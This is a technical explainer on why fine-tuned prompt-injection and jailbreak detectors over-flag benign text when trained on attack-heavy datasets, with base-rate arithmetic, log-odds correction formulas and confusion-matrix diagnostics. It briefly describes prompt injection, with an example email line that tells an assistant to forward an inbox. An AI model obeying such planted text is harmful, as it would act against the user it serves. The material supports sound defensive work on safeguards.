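# Over-flagging in fine-tuned attack classifiers trained on too many attack examples: causes, diagnosis and correction

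## What an attack classifier does and how its errors are counted

An attack classifier is a model that reads text before it reaches a large language model and labels it as an attack or as benign. An attack may be a prompt injection, which is text that tries to replace the instructions an application gave its model (for example, a line in an email telling an assistant to forward the whole inbox). It may also be a jailbreak, which tries to get around a model's safety training, or a direct request for something harmful.

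*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector passes benign queries to the model unchanged and blocks the others. When a query is blocked, the user gets a refusal. If the model is an agent, meaning that it calls tools such as a calendar or an email search, the classifier can also screen what the tools return before the agent sees it. Neither use requires retraining the model, which is much of the appeal.

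Many of these classifiers miss few attacks but flag a great deal of harmless text, a pattern known as over-flagging ("over-defense" in many papers). One obvious possible cause is that some public training datasets contain far more attacks than benign examples, while the inputs a classifier sees in use are mostly benign. There are other possible causes, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how a classifier reaches a decision and which error rates depend on the mix of inputs.

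### How a language model becomes a classifier

Developers usually build an attack classifier from a pretrained encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors instead of continuing it. The most common choice is Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3, which is the base for PIGuard, Meta's Prompt Guard, and the detectors from the companies ProtectAI and deepset. Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Fourteen were small text classifiers of roughly this kind, with 68 to 596 million parameters, and one generated its verdict as text.

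Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, gives the recipe in full. The training set held 4,212 labelled prompts, 2,002 of them attacks. For each prompt the encoder produces a vector that stands for the text as a whole. A classification head, which is one linear layer with random starting weights, converts that vector into two numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into a score p, the model's probability of "attack":

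p = exp(z_attack) / (exp(z_attack) + exp(z_benign))

The score p depends only on the difference between the two logits, which equals the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2.

Before training, the scores are close to arbitrary. Cross-entropy loss measures how far they are from the correct labels. An attack with score p adds −ln p to the loss, and a benign example adds −ln(1−p), so an attack scored 0.9 adds about 0.1 and one scored 0.1 adds 2.3. Training adjusts the weights one batch at a time to lower the batch's average loss. Akhi used batches of 16, went through the data twice, and trained the whole encoder along with the head. Every example has equal weight in the average, which is how the class ratio (the ratio of attacks to benign examples, such as 90/10) affects the scores.

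The system flags an input if its score is at or above a threshold. Akhi's classifier picks the class with the larger logit, which is equivalent to using the usual default threshold of 0.5. Nothing about the task makes 0.5 the right threshold. It would be the natural choice if missed attacks and false alarms were equally harmful and the scores were calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of inputs with a score of 0.7 were attacks.

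Other classifiers write their verdict as text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 reads a conversation and produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard also answer in text. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives a formula for getting a score from such a model, which is the softmax above with the logits of the words "unsafe" and "safe" in place of the head's two outputs. Developers can also fine-tune these models further. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts.

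It is disputed whether every guard of this type yields a usable score. According to *OpenGuardrails*, which describes a competing product, Qwen3Guard's first-token logits are useless for thresholding because the model learned to write a textual tag. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), however, evaluated probabilities from Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, and both models did worse on measures of reliability than on plain classification. Another option is to ask a general-purpose model a yes-or-no question without fine-tuning it, as Liu did with two "judges", and compare the probability of "Yes" with that of "No". Such a judge has no fine-tuning set, so there is no class ratio to get wrong.

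### Four cells and the measures built on them

Each input in a labelled test set falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix, depending on its true label and the classifier's prediction. By convention, attacks are the positive class. The table shows the cells and the usual measures for two classifiers that Akhi ran on the same 811 attacks and 418 benign prompts.

| Quantity | Definition | Akhi's classifier | deepset's classifier |
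|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | attacks flagged | 533 | 811 |
| False negatives (FN) | attacks let through | 278 | 0 |
| False positives (FP) | benign inputs flagged | 24 | 332 |
| True negatives (TN) | benign inputs let through | 394 | 86 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 65.7% | 100% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 5.7% | 79.4% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 95.7% | 71.0% |
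| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 77.9% | 83.0% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals the formula in the table.

The deepset classifier missed no attacks but flagged four in five harmless prompts. Akhi's classifier has the opposite weakness of missing attacks, largely because Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of its training data to test it on them. Yet the deepset classifier has the higher F1. F1 ignores true negatives, so a model that flags nearly everything can still score well on a test set that is two-thirds attacks. Labeling every input an attack would give an F1 of 79.5% here, which also beats Akhi's classifier. A team that chooses its detector by F1 on an attack-heavy test set may well choose one that over-flags. In a milder example from *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 3 and 4 trail the leading guards on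 F1 but correctly pass 94.8% and 93.2% of the prompts in PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

All these figures belong to one threshold. A threshold sweep measures recall and false-positive rate at every threshold from 0 to 1, and a plot of recall against false-positive rate gives the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"). The area under that curve, the AUC, has a simple reading:

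AUC = P(a random attack scores higher than a random benign input) + ½ P(the two scores tie)

An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. AUC does not depend on the ratio of classes in the test set, so it can be compared across test sets with different ratios. However, it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. When Liu gave a small detector named Sheltron the user's request as well as the tool output, its AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

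### Why the attack rate in use matters

Recall depends only on the attacks and the false-positive rate only on the benign inputs, so neither changes when the proportion of attacks changes, provided the kinds of attacks and benign inputs stay the same. Precision depends on both groups, and therefore on the attack rate in use, which is the share of attacks in the deployed classifier's traffic.

Take a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 10,000 messages of which 100 are attacks. It flags 95 of the attacks. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 benign messages, which is 495. Of the 590 flags, 95 are right, and precision is 16%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign messages the same classifier would have a precision of 95%. In general, for attack rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f:

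precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With recall held at 95%, the formula gives these values:

| Attack rate in use | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

When attacks are rare, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate, and better recall barely improves it. At a 1% attack rate and a 5% false-positive rate, raising recall from 95% to 100% would lift precision only from 16.1% to 16.8%. The deepset classifier had 71% precision on Akhi's test set, but its precision would drop to 1.3% at a 1% attack rate if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

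Jacob and colleagues call this the base-rate problem and account for it by comparing detectors' recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, their detector caught 65.3% of attacks and Meta's Prompt Guard caught 9.4%.

There are few good figures for the attack rate in real traffic. Chu and colleagues built a dataset in which 7.18% of prompts are unsafe and describe that share as natural, in line with an earlier study of real conversations. But the rate in their source data appears to be lower. They used automated screening to select 930 of 21,012 distinct prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese assistant, and human annotators judged 48 of the 930 unsafe. That is about 0.2% of all the prompts, if the screening missed no unsafe ones. These figures are for harmful requests. The rate of prompt injections could be quite different, and will vary with how easily outsiders can get text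 in front of the model.

When a false positive occurs, the user loses an answer or, with an agent, possibly the whole task. Liu found that ProtectAI's second detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Because a single flag is enough to stop a task, these false positives would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

Classifiers are especially likely to flag people who do security work by mistake, because their ordinary requests resemble attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block ambiguous security requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, which may have a defensive purpose, as well as some requests that are probably benign. A newly trained classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic explained the blocking as a deliberate safety margin, and there is no public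 evidence that the class ratio of the training data caused it. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the later Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

### Where the training examples come from

Attacks are easy to find in bulk because people collect them deliberately. Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack and defend prompts, yielded more than 563,000 attacks. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, whose entrants tried to trick an email assistant, drew about 460,000 submissions. Templates can generate even more. BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in outside content, supplies clean emails, tables and code answers, a set of attack strings, and rules for inserting a string at the start, middle or end of a text. One harmless email can therefore produce a hundred attack rows but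 only one benign row.

No one runs contests to collect benign text such as ordinary email. Companies hold most real benign traffic and cannot readily publish their users' messages. Most security researchers have probably found the harmless text that companies could publish too dull to collect. Researchers therefore reuse existing benign text or produce their own. Jacob and colleagues took their benign examples from existing collections of chatbot conversations and instruction-following data. Liu replayed the tool calls of two agent benchmarks to get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless.

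The resulting datasets differ enormously, as the row counts that Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, tabulated for six public sets make plain:

| Dataset | Attacks | Benign | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Agentic IPI | 1,272 | 0 | 100% |
| BIPIA (generated rows) | 175,000 | 1,200 | 99.3% |
| Neuralchemy | 3,736 | 2,538 | 59.5% |
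| PromptShield | 16,441 | 26,984 | 37.9% |
| ShieldLM | 18,965 | 35,197 | 35.0% |
| NotInject | 0 | 339 | 0% |

Some public datasets, such as PromptShield and ShieldLM, contain more benign examples than attacks. NotInject consists entirely of hard negatives, which are benign examples that resemble attacks, in this case because they contain words such as "ignore". But the sets differ so much in size that one can determine the proportion of attacks in the combined data. Pooling all six would produce a dataset with 76% attacks, or 38% without BIPIA.

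Even 38% is far above the few percent or less that the Taiwanese data suggest for real use. A change in the class ratio between training and use is called prior shift, or label shift, if attacks and benign inputs each look the same as before. That condition is hard to meet. For example, BIPIA's benign rows are emails, tables and code answers, and a classifier that guards a shop's customer-service bot will see few of these.

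## How far an attack-heavy training set moves the decision boundary

If training and use differ only in the ratio of attacks to benign inputs (prior shift), the difference adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of every score. That amount depends only on the two ratios, so you can calculate it before training. The number of extra false positives it causes depends on how much attacks and benign inputs overlap.

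### The constant in every score

Suppose a text appears many times in a training set, with a share q of its copies labeled "attack". A classifier that gives the text a score of p has an average loss of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) on those copies, which is lowest at p = q. Real prompts rarely repeat word for word, but the same holds for groups of prompts that the classifier cannot tell apart. A well-fitted classifier therefore outputs the share of attacks among similar training examples, and that share depends on how many examples of each class the developers collected.

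If a phrase occurs in 6% of attacks and 2% of benign inputs, a training set with 1,000 of each will contain it in 60 attacks and 20 benign examples. The best score for a prompt, based on the phrase alone, is then 0.75. In a set of 1,800 attacks and 200 benign examples, the counts are 108 and 4, and the best score rises to 0.96. In traffic with a 1% attack rate, only 2.9% of the inputs with the phrase would be attacks. Yet the phrase is equally informative in all three cases, because it is always three times as common in attacks as in benign inputs.

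Bayes' rule separates what the input contributes from what the ratio contributes. For an input x and a share π of attacks in the data:

P(attack | x) / P(benign | x) = [P(x | attack) / P(x | benign)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Taking logarithms gives the log-odds of a well-fitted score:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln[P(x | attack) / P(x | benign)] + ln[π/(1 − π)]

The log likelihood ratio, ln[P(x | attack) / P(x | benign)], measures the evidence in the input, which is how much more common such an input is among attacks than among benign inputs. The class ratio does not affect it. The other term, ln[π/(1 − π)], is the same for every input. For the imaginary phrase, the evidence is ln 3 = 1.10. Training on a 50/50 set adds nothing to this, while training on a 90/10 set adds ln 9 = 2.20, for a total of 3.30, which corresponds to the score of 0.96.

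To convert a score p from one class ratio to another, one subtracts the old constant and adds the new one:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln[π_train/(1 − π_train)] + ln[π_use/(1 − π_use)]

p′ is the corrected score, π_train is the share of attacks in the training data, and π_use is the attack rate in use, which a team usually has to estimate. For a training set with 90% attacks and a 1% attack rate in use, the correction to the log-odds is −2.197 − 4.595 = −6.79, so a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of about 0.1%. An input would need a score of 0.9989 to have an even chance of being an attack.

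| Training data | Share of attacks | Constant from training | Total excess at a 1% attack rate | True probability behind a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | 37.9% | −0.50 | 4.10 | 1.6% |
| Balanced set | 50% | 0 | 4.60 | 1.0% |
| Six public sets pooled | 76% | 1.18 | 5.77 | 0.3% |
| 90/10 set | 90% | 2.20 | 6.79 | 0.1% |
| BIPIA alone | 99.3% | 4.98 | 9.58 | 0.007% |

Most of the 6.79 excess comes from attacks being rare in use, rather than from the 90/10 training set. With perfectly balanced training data, the excess would still be 4.60.

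The conversion rule is old. Margineantu (2000), in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, multiplied each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. For a score of 0.5 and the change from 90% to 1%, this gives 0.0056 for "attack" and 4.95 for "benign". These do not add up to 1, because Margineantu also assumed that the overall mix of inputs stays the same, which is impossible if the class frequencies change and the classes differ. Dividing each number by their sum repairs this and gives 0.1% again. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the full formula for a change of base rate from b to b′:

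p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

This formula is equivalent to the log-odds version, which *AdaPCLA* (2026) proves for a model that generates health records. Elkan pointed out that the formula applies to true probabilities, regardless of how a classifier estimates them. Its results are exact if the classifier's scores were correct at the old base rate, and otherwise only as accurate as those scores.

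### A worked example

Counting false positives also requires knowing how the evidence is distributed. Suppose some underlying measurement follows a normal distribution in each class, with equal variance and means three standard deviations apart. The evidence is then also normal in each class, with a mean of −4.5 for benign inputs and +4.5 for attacks, and a standard deviation of 3 in both.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags an input if its evidence plus the constant is at least 0. After training on a 50/50 set, it flags inputs with evidence above 0. After 90/10 training, it flags everything above −2.20. After 99/1 training the cut-off is −4.60, which is slightly below the benign average, so the classifier flags more than half of all benign inputs. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, the results are:

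| Training ratio | Constant added | False positives | Missed attacks | Precision at a 1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 12% |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 221 | 13 | 4% |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 513 | 1 | 2% |

Raising the share of attacks in the training set from 50% to 90% catches 54 more attacks but adds 154 false positives. Raising it further to 99% catches another 12 attacks and adds another 292 false positives.

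All three classifiers rank the inputs in the same order, because adding the same number to every log-odds preserves their order. For example, inputs with evidence of −3 and +1 score 0.05 and 0.73 after 50/50 training, 0.31 and 0.96 after 90/10 training, and 0.83 and 0.996 after 99/1 training. The classifiers therefore have the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.983, and differ only in which point on the curve corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

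For the same reason, changing the threshold fully corrects the shift. The 90/10 classifier makes 67 errors of each kind at a threshold of 0.9, and the 99/1 classifier does the same at 0.99. If the two classes are equally common in use, the right threshold is the positive class's share of the training data. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) derives this rule for networks with a sigmoid output, the two-class equivalent of softmax. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that, with two classes, correcting the log-odds is equivalent to moving the threshold.

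The size of the effect depends on how well the evidence separates the classes. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the cut-off for two normal distributions with a variance of 1 and means μ₀ and μ₁:

cut-off = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 − ln[π/(1 − π)] / (μ₁ − μ₀)

The constant is divided by the distance between the means, so when the classes are far apart, the boundary moves less, and fewer inputs lie near it. If the means are five standard deviations apart, switching from a 50/50 to a 90/10 training set raises the false positives from 6 to 20 per 1,000. If they are only two apart, false positives rise from 159 to 539 per 1,000. A detector therefore needs to separate its classes well to tolerate a badly skewed training set.

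In the worked example with means three standard deviations apart, training on data with the same attack rate as real traffic gives the fewest total errors. When that rate is 1%, the classifier would make 1 false positive per 1,000 benign inputs and miss 513 of 1,000 attacks, and precision rises to 80%. Few security teams would accept that many missed attacks, because they consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

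### Class proportions as a substitute for costs

Elkan was writing about such unequal costs, in areas like credit card fraud and bank loans. If correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

p* = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy and implicitly decide at 0.5. Practitioners who wanted another threshold often changed the class proportions in the training data instead, but according to Elkan nobody had published the general formula for doing it correctly. By Elkan's theorem, a developer who has a learner that decides at p₀ and wants the decisions that belong to p* should multiply the number of negative examples by

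[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀]

When p₀ is 0.5, the factor is p*/(1 − p*), so a developer who wants the default 0.5 threshold to behave like a 0.9 threshold needs nine times as many benign examples.

The theorem can also be used in reverse, to find the threshold that a training mix implies. A 90/10 training set has a ninth of the benign examples that a balanced set with the same attacks would have. Solving p*/(1 − p*) = 1/9 gives p* = 0.1, so the classifier flags everything that a balanced classifier would score at 0.1 or higher. This threshold would be sensible if attacks and benign inputs were equally common in use and a missed attack did nine times as much harm as a false alarm. At a 1% attack rate, a miss would have to do 891 times as much harm to justify it. That may be reasonable for an agent with access to a bank account, but the size of a public dataset is a poor basis for setting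 the threshold.

After proving the theorem, Elkan argued that rebalancing has little effect on some common learning methods. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, then combines the models using the class frequencies. Rebalancing changes only those frequencies, so there is little reason to expect better decisions at any particular ratio. Naive Bayes, the best-known version, treats the features as independent within each class. It tends to rank examples correctly, but its probabilities are usually far too close to 0 or 1. Rebalancing still adds the constant to the log-odds, but adding 2.20 to log-odds of −20 doesn't change the decision. Elkan advised finding a suitable threshold for naive Bayes by experiment.

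The class ratio also has fairly little effect on how decision trees grow. Elkan proved that one splitting criterion, based on the square root of p(1 − p), selects the same attribute whatever the class ratio, and expected other criteria to behave similarly. But when all classes but one are rare, C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns everything to the common class. Elkan therefore recommended training on the data as they are, then making decisions from the estimated probabilities.

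### Why only the intercept changes in logistic regression

Logistic regression resembles an attack classifier more closely than naive Bayes or a decision tree does. It computes the log-odds as an intercept plus a weighted sum of the input's features. The political scientists King and Zeng studied it because wars are rare. Their data had 303,814 observations, each of one pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of those were of pairs at war. Gathering good data on every peaceful pair would have been very expensive, so they wanted to know whether researchers could collect data on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs without distorting the results.

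They can, with one correction. If the model has the right form, the estimated weights on the features converge on the correct values whatever the class ratio in the sample. Only the intercept is off, and one corrects it by subtracting

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

where τ is the share of positives in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. With ȳ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01 this is ln(99 × 9), the same 6.79 as before. King and Zeng did not claim the result as new. They trace it to work by econometricians and epidemiologists in the 1970s.

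An alternative is to weight each class in the loss so that the weighted class proportions match the population's. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the weights then determine the class ratio that the scores reflect, though this is less dependable in large networks. King and Zeng found weighting somewhat more robust when the model has the wrong form, but slightly less efficient when the form is right.

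King and Zeng identified a second source of bias, which arises when one class has few examples. A small sample rarely includes the most extreme members of a class, so the model underestimates how far the class extends and puts the boundary too close to it. In an attack-heavy dataset, the benign class is the small one. Ten benign prompts are unlikely to include any that look much like attacks, so a classifier trained on them will too often flag benign prompts that do. For 990 attacks and 10 benign examples, King and Zeng's approximation for a simple model with one feature of known weight gives an intercept error of only 0.05, compared with 4.60 from the class ratio. The error could be larger in a model with many more weights to estimate. Unlike the constant from the class ratio, it shrinks as the dataset grows.

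Experiments on resampled data agree with the theory. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 study in which Goorbergh and colleagues balanced the classes in several ways before fitting logistic regressions. The models strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer class, and their AUC was no higher than without resampling. Moving the threshold improved the balance between the two kinds of error just as much as resampling did. In another study from the review, Yang and colleagues fitted 1,566 models to four health databases and found that resampling generally inflated the estimated risks without raising the AUC.

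### Whether fine-tuned networks follow the formula

The classification head on top of an encoder is a logistic regression, with the components of the encoder's vector as its features and the head's bias as its intercept. If developers trained only the head, King and Zeng's result would apply to it under the same assumptions. But they usually train the encoder as well and stop after a few passes through the data, so whether the full constant appears in the scores has to be tested.

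The shift toward flagging probably appears early in training. Suppose a new head gives every prompt a score p of 0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p − 1 for an attack and p for a benign example, so in a batch with 90% attacks and 10% benign examples it averages 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the first updates push all scores up. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck (2024) proved that deep linear networks pass through a phase in which their outputs match the label frequencies and ignore the input, and observed the same phase in convolutional networks on image tasks. An attack classifier in this phase would give every prompt a score of 0.9, or a log-odds of ln 9.

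Networks can retain some of the training set's class frequencies after training. *Improving CNN classifiers by estimating test-time priors* (2018) describes image networks fine-tuned for two species-recognition contests, whose validation sets contained equal numbers of each species. Correcting the outputs for the known difference in class frequencies between the training and validation sets raised accuracy by 4.0 and 3.9 percentage points. The correction would very probably not have helped if the networks had not learned the training frequencies, but the gain doesn't show whether they learned them fully.

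Changing the class ratio late in training can have almost no effect. In *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature*, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) first trained networks on equal numbers of images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They then raised one class's share from 10% to 19% and trained only the output layer for 60 more updates. By the formula, the log-odds of that class should have risen by ln(19/9) = 0.747. On images of that class, they rose by an average of 0.007, about a hundredth of the prediction.

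The likely reason is that the networks were already confident. On the training images, they gave the target class an average probability of 99.7% for images of that class and 0.05% for other images. The average over a whole batch was 18.98%, and the class's share of the batch was 19%. The output bias moves in proportion to the difference between those two numbers, so a difference this small would barely move it. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh do not consider this a complete explanation, and they note that their experiment covers only 60 updates and two target classes and does not separate the effect of the proportions from that of the particular images.

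The effect of an attack-heavy training set depends on how confident the classifier is before fine-tuning. A new head on a pretrained encoder starts with low-confidence predictions, so its scores will probably come to reflect the ratio of attacks to benign examples in the training set. Briefly fine-tuning an already confident detector on a new, attack-heavy dataset is closer to the CIFAR-10 experiment. The detector's scores may still reflect the ratio in its original training data, in which case a correction based on the new dataset would be wrong.

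Some evidence also comes from language models, but it is harder to interpret. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small general-purpose model, on product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. One version of the data had about 20% negative reviews and another had 50%. On film reviews, both models leaned towards answering "negative", and the model trained on 50% negatives did so more, which is the direction that prior shift predicts. That model was 57.8% accurate on film reviews, compared with 77.2% for the other, but it did better on a toxicity task, with 50.1% against 39.1%.

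Krishna and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the models' tendency to label film reviews negative. Negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones, so the models may have learned to label long texts negative, and film reviews of both kinds are long. The study also measured the effect only on other tasks, not on new Flipkart reviews, where the formula would apply most directly. It shows that class proportions can affect a fine-tuned language model's answers, but not that they add a predictable constant.

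Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) report the most direct test on the type of encoder that attack classifiers use, in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large on five classification tasks, resampled the test sets to change the class frequencies, and then corrected the scores using the true new frequencies. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. On HateXplain, a set of hateful, offensive and ordinary posts, the correction reduced the error from 0.140 to 0.097. On financial news, it reduced the error only from 0.114 to 0.103.

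The formula helped, but most of the error remained. The model's error on the original HateXplain test set was 0.141 before any change in the frequencies. It assigned at least 90% confidence to its predictions for 54.1% of the posts, and 84.2% of those predictions were correct. The shifts in this experiment were also moderate, far smaller than a move from 90% attacks to 1%.

### When the calculation fails

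These mixed results are consistent with the formula's assumptions, which require the classes to overlap in the training data. If some boundary separates them perfectly, logistic regression has no finite solution, and King and Zeng exclude this case. The loss keeps falling as the log-odds grow, so the class ratio no longer determines where the scores settle. A network with hundreds of millions of weights can separate a few thousand training prompts almost perfectly, even if new attacks and benign inputs overlap substantially.

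The formula treats scores as true probabilities, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) says that networks tend to be overconfident because they overfit. Suppose a network triples all the log-odds in the worked example after 90/10 training. It still makes 221 false positives per 1,000 at a threshold of 0.5, because that threshold is a log-odds of zero, which tripling doesn't change. But subtracting ln 9 from its log-odds removes only a third of the shift, leaving 156 false positives instead of 67.

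In extreme cases the scores saturate, crowding together near 0 or 1. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) documents this in a detector of AI-written Kazakh text, built on a multilingual relative of DeBERTa-v3. Machine-written passages and the highest-scoring human ones scored in the same narrow band just below 1. Detectors from three training runs with the same recipe, each with a threshold calibrated for a false-positive rate of about 1%, caught between 89.3% and 99.8% of the familiar kinds of machine text. With one change to the training data, the range widened to between 32.4% and 99.7%. For a classifier trained on a 90/10 mix and used where 1% of inputs are attacks, the corrected threshold is 0.9989, which could easily fall inside such a band.

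Elkan's theorem also requires the distribution within each class to stay the same when a developer duplicates, deletes or reweights examples. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients differ from the general population in having sought medical care as well as in having cancer, and a model would confuse the two. A classifier trained on attacks from an online game and benign prompts from a chatbot archive could similarly confuse where a prompt came from with whether it is an attack.

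The correction formula can fail even when artificial examples stay close to the originals. Zewen Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested it on models made of many decision trees. It worked after random deletion of examples from the larger class, but not after SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between existing members of the smaller class and so changes what that class looks like.

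It is difficult to change only the ratio of attacks to benign prompts when combining attack datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. Merging two similar sets leaves 17, of which six contain only attacks, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both. Adding or removing any of the eleven single-class sets changes the ratio, but it also changes what the attacks or the benign prompts look like, which the formula doesn't account for.

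## Reading one-sided errors in a confusion matrix

A classifier that over-flags produces false positives much more often than misses. This should be visible in its confusion matrix, but the raw counts also depend on how many attacks and benign inputs the test set contains. Error rates are therefore the best place to start, followed by the share of inputs flagged, and then a significance test and confidence intervals. The classifier trained on 90% attacks in the previous section's worked example is a good test case, with 221 false positives on 1,000 benign inputs and 13 misses on 1,000 attacks.

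### Four checks on a balanced test set

The first step is to calculate the error rate within each true class. Dividing the false positives by the number of benign inputs gives 22.1%, and dividing the misses by the number of attacks gives 1.3%. Raw counts give the same ratio here because the classes are equal in size, but they often are not. Akhi's classifier had 278 misses and 24 false positives, a ratio of almost 12 to 1, but its miss rate of 34.3% was only six times its false-positive rate of 5.7% because the test set contained nearly twice as many attacks as benign prompts.

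Next, compare the share of inputs flagged with the share that are attacks. The 90/10 classifier flagged 987 attacks and 221 benign inputs, which is 60.4% of the test set, and only 50% were attacks. The surplus of 208 flags is the number of false positives minus the number of misses, as it always is:

(TP + FP) − (TP + FN) = FP − FN

A team that knows how many attacks are in its test set needs only the number of flags to compare the share of examples that are attacks with the share that are flagged. caret's *Create a confusion matrix*, the help page for a function in the statistical language R, lists these shares in the function's standard output as "prevalence" and "detection prevalence".

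The third check is whether chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of error. McNemar's test starts from the assumption that an error is equally likely to be a false positive or a miss, and ignores the correct decisions:

χ² = (FP − FN)² / (FP + FN)

If the assumption holds and there are enough errors, χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the 90/10 classifier, χ² is 208²/234 = 185, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

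Machine-learning researchers mostly use McNemar's test to compare two models' predictions on the same inputs. In a tutorial on model evaluation, Raschka warns against confusing the table used for that comparison with a single model's confusion matrix. The arithmetic is the same for both, and caret's function applies the test to a single model's matrix, so a reported "McNemar p-value" could refer to either.

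The test has several versions, which can disagree when there are few errors. With seven errors of one kind and one of the other, the formula above gives p = 0.034, while the "exact" version gives 0.070. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs each in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They advise against the exact version and the common "continuity correction" because both miss real differences too often. The formula above did well, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5.4% at a nominal 5%. The mid-p version also did well. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, which gives 0.039 for the seven-to-one example.

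Finally, put a confidence interval on each rate. The textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when there are few errors. For one error in 200 its lower limit is below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

It gives an interval of 19.6% to 24.8% for the example's false-positive rate and 0.8% to 2.2% for its miss rate. *SALLIE* (2026), which describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval when there are no errors. The upper limit for n examples is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The deepset classifier missed none of Akhi's 811 attacks, so its true miss rate on attacks like those is probably below 0.45%.

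These checks show that the errors are one-sided, which is not necessarily a fault. A team may have chosen a low threshold to miss fewer attacks.

### The same classifier on an attack-heavy test set

Developers often hold back a random part of their data as a test set, which gives it the same class ratio as the training set. On a test set of 900 attacks and 100 benign inputs, the 90/10 classifier would make about 22 false positives and 12 misses. The table compares it with the example's other classifier, which was trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs and makes 67 false positives per 1,000 benign inputs and 67 misses per 1,000 attacks.

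| Measure | 90/10 classifier, balanced test | 50/50 classifier, balanced test | 90/10 classifier, 90% attacks | 50/50 classifier, 90% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 22.1% | 6.7% | 22% | 7% |
| Miss rate | 1.3% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Share flagged | 60.4% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 93.3% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Precision | 81.7% | 93.3% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| F1 | 89.4% | 93.3% | 98.1% | 96.2% |

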